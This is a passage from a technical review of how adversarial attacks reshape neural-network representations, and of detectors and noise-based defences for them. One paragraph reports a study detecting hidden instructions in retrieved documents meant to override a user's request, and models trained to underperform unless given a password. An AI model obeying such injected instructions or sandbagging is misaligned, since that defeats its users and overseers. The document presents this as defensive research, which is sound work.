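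In the first layers, most neighbours of the adversarial inputs came from the correct class. With PGD, almost all of them came from the wrong class after several layers in the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network. In the convolutional MNIST network, this switch happened only at the end. With the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, most neighbours often still came from the correct class even near the last hidden layer. The one-pixel-at-a-time attack ended with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class.

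A network can misclassify a point even when most of its neighbours belong to the correct class. Suppose cats have values up to 4 along some direction, dogs have values of 6 or more, and the network's decision boundary is at 4.5. If an attack moves a cat to 4.6, the network labels it a dog, although the nearest clean cat is 0.6 away and the nearest clean dog is 1.4 away.

The attacks may differ mainly because they stop at different points. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so they tend to end just past the boundary, while PGD keeps raising the error after crossing it. On CIFAR-10, the average PGD change was about seven times as long as the ℓ2 attack's.

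Distances in layers of different widths are hard to compare, so Pócoš and colleagues also converted each position back into pixels. They approximated an attacked image's representation as a weighted average of its neighbours' representations, then blended the neighbours' images with the same weights. In almost all cases, the blend moved closer to images of the predicted class from layer to layer. The shift was gradual in the fully connected network and happened mostly in the last few layers of the other two networks.

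They used the soft nearest neighbour loss to compare attacked images with clean test images from all classes. In the MNIST networks, the two sets were highly mixed in the hidden layers and became slightly less mixed towards the end of the network, with the change starting earliest for PGD. They didn't compute the loss for CIFAR-10 because the search for the temperature T was unstable. Together with the neighbour counts, the MNIST results suggest that attacked digits mostly stay in regions that clean digits occupy, although sometimes in the region of the wrong digit.

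Noise patterns that the networks confidently classified as digits stayed almost completely separate from the test images and, in the late layers, split into ten clusters, one per class. A network can therefore make a confident prediction from a representation unlike that of any clean image.

#### Correct information in the middle layers

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) followed attacked CIFAR-10 images through two ordinary networks. After each block of layers, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between an image's representation and the average for each class. Clean images became steadily more similar to the average of their own class. Attacked images began closer to the correct class and moved towards a wrong one in the later layers.

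They used this path to build a classifier that needs no retraining. It flags an image as attacked if the image's path is not similar enough to that of any class. Unflagged images get the network's usual label. For each flagged image, three middle layers vote, each choosing the class with the most similar average.

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, usual output | 92.03% | 4.91% |
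| ResNet-20, with middle layers | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20, adversarially trained | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18, usual output | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, with middle layers | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 78.48% | 50.74% |

Accuracy on clean images fell because the method wrongly flagged some of them and passed those to the less accurate middle layers. The ResNet-20's late layers gathered each class tightly around its average, but the ResNet-18 did about as well without special training.

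The evidence from Sun and colleagues supports the conclusion that middle layers still hold information about the correct class after an attack has changed the final answer. It is too limited to establish their broader conclusion that ordinary networks have some inherent robustness, because the attack targeted only the usual output and they chose the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked images.

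#### Attacked images of one class

An attack may also scatter the images of one class or leave them together. Kotyan and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 classes and computed k* from the output scores of two ResNet-50 networks.

| Network | Attack strength | Fractured classes | Overlapped | Clustered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 935 | 56 | 9 | 76.15% |
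| Ordinary | 2/255 | 980 | 15 | 5 | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 996 | 4 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 975 | 20 | 5 | 65.28% |
| Adversarially trained | 2/255 | 983 | 14 | 3 | 51.29% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 996 | 3 | 1 | 16.69% |

Attacks increased the number of fractured classes in both networks, but the counts are a poor guide to accuracy. At a strength of 2/255, the two networks had almost the same counts, yet one classified half the images correctly and the other none. Five classes in the ordinary network remained clustered even though it misclassified every image in them, because their attacked images moved to the wrong place together.

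#### How far the representations move

Another way to locate an attacked image is to measure its distance from its clean version. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, did this for 48 small MNIST networks. Three had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. They reduced the last hidden layer to three dimensions and divided the distance between each image's clean and attacked positions by the median distance between clean images.

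When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network on the attack used in its training, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, the representations in these networks moved farther than those in the other networks at the three highest attack strengths. At the highest strength, they moved 0.233 of the median distance, and only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

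This disagreement arises largely because the tests were unequal. The ℓ∞ attack in this study is not the usual FGSM, which changes every pixel by the full limit. It changes only the most influential pixel that much and the others in proportion to their influence. At the same nominal strength, an ordinary network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. When all the networks faced FGSM at the highest strength, accuracy and movement gave the same order:

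| Training | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Movement, relative to the median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the movement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%, so the two measures are still not interchangeable. How much a movement affects accuracy depends on its direction and on how close the boundary is.

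### Vision-language and language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and captions in a shared space, where a matching pair should lie close together. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on these models push representations away from the clean ones. In their theoretical analysis, they find that the expected distance to a random clean image is larger for an attacked image than for its clean version.

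The earlier formula for the mean squared distance between two sets applies here if we treat the attacked point as a set with no spread. An attack therefore increases the mean squared distance to the clean representations exactly when it moves the point farther from their centre.

That increase can be small even when the attacked point is clearly unusual. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that representations in these models vary mainly along a few directions, more so than in a ResNet-50 classifier. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and an attack moves a point from the centre by 0.5 in the second direction. Its mean squared distance to the other points rises only from 25.01 to 25.26. Its Mahalanobis distance from the centre, which accounts for the spread in each direction, rises from 0 to 5 because the point has moved five standard deviations. They use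 four scores for detection: the Mahalanobis distance, LID, the distance to the nearest neighbours, and an estimate of local density. They report reliable detection across several models and attacks.

Attacks on language models usually add or change text, so they have no direct equivalent of a small change in pixels. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that combine a user's request with a retrieved document. Some of the documents contained a hidden instruction meant to override the request. They took the representation of each prompt's last token from six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

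They described the resulting clouds with *persistent homology*, which links points over longer and longer distances and tracks how the cloud's shape changes. Every point starts out separate, then points merge into groups, and loops form and later fill in. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at distances of 1 and 2, so their mean merging distance is 1.5.

At each layer, Fay and colleagues compared 64 random samples of 4,096 clean prompts with 64 samples of 4,096 prompts that contained hidden instructions. In the samples with hidden instructions, points merged at larger distances on average, so the prompts were more dispersed at small scales. There were also fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. The pattern appeared in all six models and in two others that they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

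In Mistral 7B, a classifier that used only these shape measurements distinguished the two kinds of sample perfectly. It classified samples of 4,096 prompts, so it couldn't detect an attack in a single prompt. A linear SVM, which can classify individual prompts, was correct on 88.75% of held-out prompts at the first layer and 100% at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32.

The hidden instructions came from collections of safety and security tests, many of them about harmful requests. The attacked prompts therefore also differed from the clean ones in subject matter, and a classifier that recognised only the subject might also score well. The clouds are clearly separate in this dataset, but that doesn't establish that the models represent attacks as such.

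### What a detector can use

If clean and attacked inputs have the same distribution of representations at a layer, no distance threshold or classifier can tell them apart from that layer alone. If the two distributions partly overlap, the total variation distance between them determines the lowest possible error, as it does for two classes. In networks with internal noise, an attack that is hard to detect because of this overlap can also have little effect.

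If two inputs have the same representation at one layer of a network without noise, and the later layers receive no other input, they have the same representation at every later layer. So in principle, the pixels contain the most evidence of an attack. But later layers can magnify small changes, like the factor of 10 in the example with cats and dogs, and this makes the remaining evidence easier to find with simple distances.

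This may be why Ma and colleagues found LID most useful near the output. In their CIFAR-10 network, LID distinguished attacked images only from the fully connected layers onward, and did so best after the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. Pócoš and colleagues studied only hidden layers, so the heavy mixing they found there doesn't contradict this result.

Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer from an image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. They trained a logistic regression on these estimates to distinguish attacked images from clean ones and from images with random noise of the same size. The table compares the AUC of this detector with that of a detector based on local density. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean or noisy one, so chance is 50%. The one-step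 attack is related to FGSM, and the optimised attack searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the image.

| Dataset | One-step attack, density | One-step attack, LID | Optimised attack, density | Optimised attack, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.12% | 96.89% | 95.15% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.92% | 82.38% | 91.35% | 98.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.39% | 97.61% | 87.41% | 97.60% |

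A detector trained only on the one-step attack also detected the optimised attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 93.32%. The two attacks therefore had similar detectable effects, although they work differently. Detection using Sun and colleagues' similarity paths was somewhat weaker. With the best threshold, it identified 80.28% of attacked images in the ResNet-20, and its accuracy in the ResNet-18 was 82.8%.

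*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) found much less separation. Joe and colleagues trained an MNIST network to gather each digit around a fixed centre, then attacked images of other digits to bring their representations as close as possible to a chosen centre. The attacked images formed clusters that overlapped the clean cluster with the same predicted label. They also saw similar overlap in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detectors, including one based on LID.

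Their evidence consists of two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which can distort distances. When Kotyan and colleagues plotted one set of ResNet-50 outputs in several ways, t-SNE showed distinct clusters while PCA showed overlap. Still, the attack directly minimised the distance that a distance-based detector would use, so one would expect overlap. Separation measured on one attack may not hold for attacks designed to evade the detector.

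Joe and colleagues trained networks to create the missing separation. During training, they repeatedly attacked the current network, assigned the successful attacks to an extra cluster and returned the failed ones to their original class. The trained detector flags an image that is too far from the centre of its predicted class, with thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of clean images. They tested it with attacks that took the detector into account, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label without being flagged. Their detector lowered the worst-case attack success rate by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier detectors.

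## When does overlap between clean and adversarial representations protect a network?

Noise inside a network can protect it when the representations of a clean photograph and its attacked copy overlap. If the noise enters at one layer and the later layers receive only the noisy result, the overlap limits how much an attack can reduce accuracy, whatever those layers compute.

### A limit on the damage

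Let p be the density of the noisy representations of a clean photograph, and q the density for one attacked copy. Let h(z) be the probability that the later layers give the correct label when they receive the representation z. This is always 0 or 1 unless those layers add noise of their own. Accuracy on the photograph is the share of noise draws for which the network is correct, so

clean accuracy − attacked accuracy = ∫ h(z) (p(z) − q(z)) dz

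The integral is largest when h is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else, and its value is then the total variation distance (TV) between the two clouds. An attack can therefore lower accuracy on that photograph by at most TV. For example, if a network is correct on 90% of draws for the clean photograph and TV is 0.2, it is correct on at least 70% of draws after the attack.

TV has a simple formula when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let s be the distance by which the attack moves the representation before the network adds noise. The two densities are equal halfway between the centres. A clean representation falls on the clean side of that midpoint with probability Φ(s/2σ), and an attacked one falls there with probability 1 − Φ(s/2σ). The difference is

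TV = 2Φ(s/2σ) − 1

| s/σ | TV, the largest possible loss of accuracy | Lowest possible error in telling clean from attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 2% |

The protection weakens quickly as attacks get stronger. For small changes, s grows roughly in proportion to the attack strength ε. Raising ε 16-fold, from 1/1020 to 4/255, could therefore increase s/σ from 0.25 to 4 and the limit on lost accuracy from 0.10 to 0.95.

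With Gaussian noise, the clean accuracy a gives a tighter limit. Accuracy under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − s/σ), which is 78% in the example with a = 90% and s/σ = 0.5. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the pixels and takes a vote over many noisy predictions, uses this kind of calculation to guarantee robustness within a stated distance. But an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, and the changes add up. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack at 8/255 can move the image by a total distance of 1.74. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, s/σ is about 7, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

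The argument also requires the attacker to choose the change before the network draws the noise. An attacker who knows the draw can tailor the attack to it. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs the network to err only once. If the network is correct on 90% of draws, ten attempts produce at least one error 65% of the time.

Overlap is sufficient for protection but not necessary. In a network without noise, the clean and attacked photographs each give a single point, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1, meaning no overlap, whenever the points differ. Such a network can still be robust if the later layers give both points the same label.

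### Estimating the overlap with a classifier

Researchers have samples from the two clouds but not their densities, so they usually train a classifier to tell clean from attacked representations. The best possible classifier has an error of 1/2 − TV/2. Any real classifier has an error e at least that large, which gives

TV ≥ 1 − 2e

The held-out score that Dapello and colleagues use is the error divided by the chance error of 1/2, so TV is at least 1 minus the score. A score of 0.2 means that TV is at least 0.8, while a score of 1 means only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. If a linear classifier can't separate the clouds, this suggests that the noise hides the attack, but the later layers are nonlinear and may still separate them.

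The score can be far from the true overlap. Suppose an attack moves half of the attacked copies by 4σ in one direction and the other half by 4σ in the opposite direction. A hyperplane can cut off only one of the two groups, so the best score is about 0.53. This proves that TV is at least 0.47, but the true TV is about 0.94.

Pooling the attacked copies causes another problem, because the limit on lost accuracy applies to one attacked image at a time. Suppose a layer has 5,000 units and each copy moves by 4σ in its own random direction. The TV between the clean cloud and the cloud of any one copy is 0.95, but with enough copies, the TV between the clean cloud and the pooled attacked cloud is only about 0.06. Even the best possible classifier would do little better than guessing on the pooled clouds, although the noise leaves each individual attack easy to detect.

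A low score doesn't prove that an attack will succeed either. The later layers may ignore the difference that the classifier found.

### Adversarial training and noise produce different geometry

Dapello and colleagues studied this question in VOneNets, image classifiers whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Dapello, Marques and others had introduced these networks in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). The first layers, called the VOneBlock, apply fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and orientations, followed by simple nonlinearities, and then add noise. An ordinary network processes the noisy output.

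The 2021 experiments compared four versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

- an ordinary network
- a network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255
- a VOneNet with Poisson-like noise, whose variance in each unit equals the unit's activity
- a VOneNet with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is the same in every unit and equals the average activity.

Dapello and colleagues measured the class manifolds under PGD attacks at strengths of 1/1020 and 1/255. The attacks widened the manifolds most in the ordinary network, less in the two VOneNets and least in the adversarially trained network. Capacity in the last layer before the output had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy across networks and attack strengths.

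Each exemplar manifold was built from 50 altered copies of one photograph, at attack strengths up to 8/255. The width of these manifolds stayed roughly stable from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network, but grew in the ordinary network and both VOneNets. The manifolds in the VOneNets were also highly entangled immediately after the noise.

Clean photographs also produce wide clouds in the VOneNets, so the capacity for attacked clouds needs to be compared with the capacity for clean ones. In the Poisson version, the capacity for clean clouds was 0.13 just after the noise and rose to 0.91 by the final pooling layer, so the later layers remove much of the noise's effect. For reference, the capacity is 2 for the single points of a noise-free network and 0.04 for unstructured clouds of 50 points, which is the floor. Dapello and colleagues divided the capacity for attacked clouds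 by the capacity for clean ones. At low attack strengths, this ratio was stable in the VOneNets but fell in the ordinary network.

They also measured the ratio in a VOneNet without noise, a ResNet50 with noise after its usual first layers, and two more adversarially trained networks. The noisy networks all behaved alike, while the noise-free VOneNet resembled the ordinary ResNet50, so the pattern comes from the noise, not the visual filters. The filters still matter for accuracy, since the earlier VOneNet work found weaker protection when noise followed standard filters.

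Each network faced changes computed from its own gradients, so the attack itself might have shaped these results. If the attack happened to produce more similar copies for one network, that network's clouds would look smaller. Dapello and colleagues checked this by giving all the networks the same random changes, which moved every colour value up or down by the full limit. These changes had less effect than the attacks, but the differences between networks were largely the same. This rules out the attack as the cause of the pattern and means that the pattern describes how the networks respond to small changes in general, including many that would never fool them.

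*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how sharply the path of a network's representations bends as an image sequence plays, and found a similar contrast. The paths became more curved in the later layers of a network with a VOneBlock, but progressively straighter in an adversarially trained vision transformer. The two networks also differ in architecture, so training may not explain the whole contrast.

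### Do small attacks fall inside the clean cloud?

A stable capacity ratio shows that attacked clouds are about as easy to separate from one another as clean ones, but not that a photograph's attacked cloud is in the same place as its clean cloud. Dapello and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to separate the two clouds directly after the noise. They used 1,000 samples of each of 20 photographs in CIFAR-10 networks, and 5,000 samples of each of ten inputs in the ImageNet VOneNet and a speech network. In all three cases, overlap was high for weak attacks and fell as the attacks grew stronger. It was therefore greatest at the attack strengths where the networks lost little accuracy, as the theory predicts.

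The scores may greatly overstate the overlap in the ImageNet network, because Dapello and colleagues first projected its representations onto 5,000 random dimensions. The VOneBlock has 512 filters at each of 56 × 56 positions, or about 1.6 million outputs. If the noise were equally strong in every unit, the projection would shrink s/σ by a factor of about 18. An attack with s/σ = 18, which leaves essentially no overlap, would then appear to have s/σ = 1 and a TV of 0.38. The trend with attack strength still holds, but we can't use the scores to determine how much accuracy the overlap guarantees.

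#### The distance histograms

The supplement to the same paper compares distances within and between the clouds in CIFAR-10 networks. Dapello and colleagues tested Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, about a quarter of the average activity before the noise, and at σ = 4.0, more than nine times that average. They also tested low and high levels of Poisson-like noise.

| Layer | Gaussian noise, from σ = 0.1 to 4.0 | Poisson-like noise, from low to high |
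|---|---|---|
| Directly after the noise | More overlap | No visible change |
| Middle of the network | More overlap | No visible change |
| Final average pooling | More overlap | Much more overlap |

The Gaussian result is consistent with the linear classifier results, which also showed more overlap as σ rose. With Poisson-like noise, the two methods gave conflicting results at some layers.

Histograms are a particularly insensitive test directly after the noise, where the layer has about 65,000 units (64 filters at each of 1,024 positions). By the formula for two Gaussian clouds, an attack that shifts all the copies together moves the between-set histogram by one standard deviation only when s/σ reaches 27. The guarantee on accuracy is almost gone by s/σ = 4. The histograms at this layer can therefore coincide even when the network has no protection.

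If later layers receive only the noisy layer's output, true overlap can't decrease in them, because any mass shared at the noisy layer stays shared. But later layers can discard variation that was hiding a difference, so the difference may show up in their histograms.

### Why more noise eventually hurts

Noise that hides an attack can also hide the differences between classes, such as cats and dogs. To study this tradeoff, Dapello and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise from σ = 0.01 (about 1/42 of the average activity) to σ = 10 (about 24 times the average), and tested each network at the noise level it was trained with.

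More noise increased both kinds of overlap, widened the class manifolds, reduced their capacity, and lowered clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack improved with some noise, then declined when there was too much.

A simple example shows how an intermediate level can be best. Suppose an input has two features, u and v, and an attack can change each by up to 2:

- u is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, without exception
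- v is 10 for cats and −10 for dogs in 90% of images, and has the opposite sign in the rest.

Without noise, a network can classify every clean image from u alone, but an attack can reverse u in every image. With noise of σ = 3 on both features, u is almost useless, so the network does best by relying on v. An attack can reduce v from 10 to 8, which rarely changes the network's answer. With σ = 30, the noise swamps v as well.

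| Noise σ | Feature the network relies on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | v | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | v | 60% | 58% |

At σ = 3, the general limit would allow the attack to lower accuracy by 36 percentage points, but the actual loss is less than one point. Most of the protection comes from which feature the network learns to use during training. After training, the network relies on v and resists the attack even without the noise.

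#### Speech networks

Dapello and colleagues found the same kind of peak in networks that recognise spoken words. Each network had to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip from 793 possibilities. Its first stage used filters modelled on the human ear to turn the sound into a *cochleagram*, a picture of how the sound's energy is spread over frequency and time. The next stage added the noise, and a ResNet50 processed the result.

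Dapello and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5. Robustness was highest at 0.125, which is about 90% of the average cochleagram value. With this much noise, the network was more robust than the ordinary network and less robust than an adversarially trained one under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, though under ℓ∞ attacks it was only slightly less accurate than the adversarially trained one. It trained in about 18 hours, compared with 114 for adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that people can often hear successful attacks on speech, so the experiment tests whether the geometry carries over to sound more than it tests a practical defence.

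The geometry largely carried over. From the noisy layer onwards, the capacity for attacked clouds stayed close to the capacity for clean ones as attacks grew stronger. In the adversarially trained network, it did so only at the final pooling layer. Attacks made the class manifolds wider and their centres more correlated in both speech and vision, but less so in the more robust networks.

#### Noise that depends on activity

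In CIFAR-10 networks with Poisson-like noise, Dapello and colleagues varied the ratio of the noise variance to the unit's activity, which is 1 for true Poisson noise. As the ratio rose, class capacity still fell, but accuracy under attack increased and then levelled off, without the later decline seen with Gaussian noise.

They suggest that the difference arises because Poisson-like noise scales with each unit's activity, while Gaussian noise is equally strong in every unit. Many units in these layers are silent for any given image. Gaussian noise makes all of them randomly active, but Poisson-like noise barely changes them, so the pattern of active and silent units can still identify the class. This could also leave the network vulnerable to attacks, because there is little noise to mask a change that activates a silent unit.

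### Does noise only hide the gradients?

Attacks such as PGD follow the network's gradient, and noise makes the gradient different on every pass. An attack may then fail to find a damaging change even though one exists. This problem, called *gradient masking*, makes a network look more robust than it is. One remedy is to average the gradient over many noise draws at each step.

Dapello and colleagues averaged over eight draws when measuring accuracy in the ImageNet and speech networks, where using more made no significant difference, and over 64 in the CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks with more steps were generally stronger, and the accuracy of the ImageNet networks fell smoothly to zero as ε grew, a pattern that useless gradients would not produce.

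The clouds for the geometric analysis were made without averaging gradients, because varied samples mattered more there than the strongest possible attack. The accuracy tests and the overlap tests therefore used different attacks. A stronger attack might move the representation farther from the clean cloud than the samples suggest, but the limit on lost accuracy has to hold for the worst allowed change.

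For a more direct check in the speech experiments, Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The gradients were now exact, but the network was still much more robust than one trained without noise. Keeping the noise on during testing made it more robust still. With the noise off, the clouds of attacked copies resembled those in the adversarially trained network. Noise thus seems to help both by changing what the later layers learn and by hiding small attacks at test time, and only the hiding depends on overlap.

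*Faults That Fortify* (2026) uses only the first of these effects. It runs the graphics processor at reduced voltage during training, so that hardware errors supply the randomness, and uses no noise in the finished network.

Switching off the noise doesn't rule out every kind of gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a fully differentiable front end that strongly masked gradients, without any of the non-differentiable steps that usually cause masking. A reviewer of the original VOneNet paper supported its acceptance after seeing extra attack controls, but remained somewhat sceptical because nobody had clearly explained why VOneNet's front end should help. The overlap analysis a year later partly explained this.

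#### A noisy defence that failed

A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how large the error can be. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the layers' scores, then takes one of the highest for each class instead of the average. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defence on 100 images from each of two datasets with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Each row below PGD adds to the attack in the row above.

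| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Changes computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over noise draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

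When Zhang and colleagues froze the noise, the network's error changed much more smoothly as they altered the image, but an obstacle to the attack remained. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average lowered accuracy more than the first round of gradient averaging did, so an evaluation that only averaged gradients would have missed much of the network's weakness.

A bug in their own first version allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

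### How the 2021 results stand

VOneNets have held up much better than that defence, but only against weak attacks. The DiCarlo Lab, which developed them, reports that they outperformed their base networks by 18% and the best methods of the time by 3% on a benchmark that combined attacks with image corruptions such as blur. A combined score doesn't show how quickly protection fades as ε rises.

In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a slightly modified VOneNet from scratch and attacked it again. They also built EVNets, which add noisy models of the retina and of the relay between the eye and the cortex. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 64 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over ten noise draws.

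| Network | Clean | ε = 1/1020 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.4% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The protection against very small attacks is therefore reproducible. At an attack size of 1/1020, the VOneNet lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 52. At 4/255, only half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the VOneNet had almost no accuracy left. This is what one would expect if the noise hides small displacements but not large ones, although Piper and colleagues didn't measure the overlap.

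They also repeated the attack at 1/255 with up to 64 noise draws per gradient, and accuracy fell only marginally, so the noise probably isn't what keeps this kind of attack from being much stronger. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they didn't need a special copy of the network for the attack, because the front end has no component like CrossMax.

Adversarial training still gave higher average accuracy across 12 attacks under three norms, at 31.3%, compared with 28.3% for the EVNet and 26.1% for the VOneNet. But it reduced accuracy on clean images more, to 62.4%. The choice between the defences depends on how strong the attacks are expected to be.

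The EVNet experiments also give evidence about the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy. When Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the earlier of the two stages, clean accuracy rose from 70.5% to 72.6%, but average accuracy under six weaker attacks fell from 53.8% to 48.5%. They strengthened the noise at the cortical stage to compensate, so the comparison tests the location of the noise more than its presence.

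#### Putting the noise where attacks go

The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. If it has covariance matrix C and the attack moves the representation by a vector **s**, the ratio s/σ in the formula for TV becomes √(**s**ᵀC⁻¹**s**). Suppose a layer has two units and an attack moves the first by 2. With a noise variance of 1 in each unit, TV is 0.68. Changing the variances to 1.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second keeps the total variance the same and lowers TV to 0.53. But TV would then be almost 1 for an attack that moves the second unit by 2.

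Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They recorded how attacks changed the activities in one layer of a small convolutional network, then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images. For comparison, they also used two other kinds of noise with the same total variance. One had equal strength in every unit, and the other varied in strength between units but had no correlations.

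With noise at the second convolutional layer and a PGD-type attack at ε = 0.1, the network with correlated noise classified 54% of images correctly. Accuracy was 37% with uncorrelated noise of varying strength and 26% with equal noise. At ε = 0.16, accuracy was 33%, 8% and 4%, in the same order, and the network without noise classified no images correctly. These results support the idea that the direction of the noise matters as well as its amount. The accuracies are upper estimates of robustness, especially if the attacks followed single noisy gradients.

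The noise matched to one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the others. Noise modelled on the network's response to random pixel noise gave similar protection, so the benefit doesn't depend on knowing the exact attack. But noise matched to one kind of ordinary image change, such as motion blur, usually gave little protection against another, such as rotation.

Preble and colleagues found that quadrupling the noise variance raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 55% at ε = 0.1. As in the earlier experiments, however, stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training remained the better defence, with 74% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Part of that advantage may come from adversarial training adjusting every layer, while the noise method retrained only the layers after the noise.

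## Does pushing classes apart make a network robust?

If overlap between classes harms a network, one remedy is to train the network to move the classes farther apart. A simple argument suggests that this should also stop attacks. Suppose the representations of cats and dogs are at least a distance g apart at some layer. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network up to that layer, so that changing an input by a distance d moves its representation by at most Ld. An attack must move a cat's representation by at least g to reach one of a dog, so it must change the photograph by at least g/L.

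An attack can cause an error with a smaller change, because it only has to reach the decision boundary. If the later layers choose whichever set is closer, the boundary is halfway between the sets, and no change smaller than g/(2L) can alter the label. With a gap g of 10 and an L of 100, this limit is 0.05.

The argument is valid, but it depends on both the gap g and L. Multiplying every representation by ten makes both ten times larger, so g/L stays the same. If the next layer's weights shrink by the same factor, the network gives the same answer to every input. A larger gap alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and neither does a smaller L, since dividing the representations by ten shrinks both.

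### The same clean representations with different robustness

Dividing the gap by the spread within each class removes the dependence on scale, but the ratio still doesn't determine robustness. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, proves this with four inputs, each a pair of numbers u and v between 0 and 1. Both inputs in the first class have u = 0.25, and both in the second have u = 0.75. In each class, one input has v = 0.4 and the other has v = 0.6.

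In the simplest version of the network, one feature falls steadily as u rises, and its sign determines the label. The distance g between the two classes' representations is 1.96, and L is 3.92, so g/(2L) is 0.25. This equals the distance from every example to the boundary, which is at u = 0.5.

Alqithami then adds a narrow spike to the feature just to the right of each class. The spikes are zero at the four examples, so the clean representations don't change. But moving an example a small distance η to the right now reverses the sign of the feature. If η is 0.01, L rises to about 200 and the boundary is 0.005 from each example. Narrower spikes bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the examples.

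Distance histograms, linear separability and capacity would be the same for both versions, because they depend only on the clean representations. Alqithami points out that the construction doesn't show that trained networks fail this way, and that showing it would require experiments with attacks.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training already separates the classes of the training images to an extreme degree. If training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on those images, the last hidden layer's representations of each class shrink towards a single point. The class centres spread out until the angle between every pair is the same and as large as possible. With ten classes, this angle, measured from the centres' overall mean, is about 96 degrees. This is called *neural collapse*. If separation were enough for robustness, a collapsed network would be very hard to attack.

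In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with two kinds of convolutional network, a VGG and a ResNet18. They trained the networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then attacked the training images. On CIFAR-10, PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images of each class no longer formed a tight cluster.

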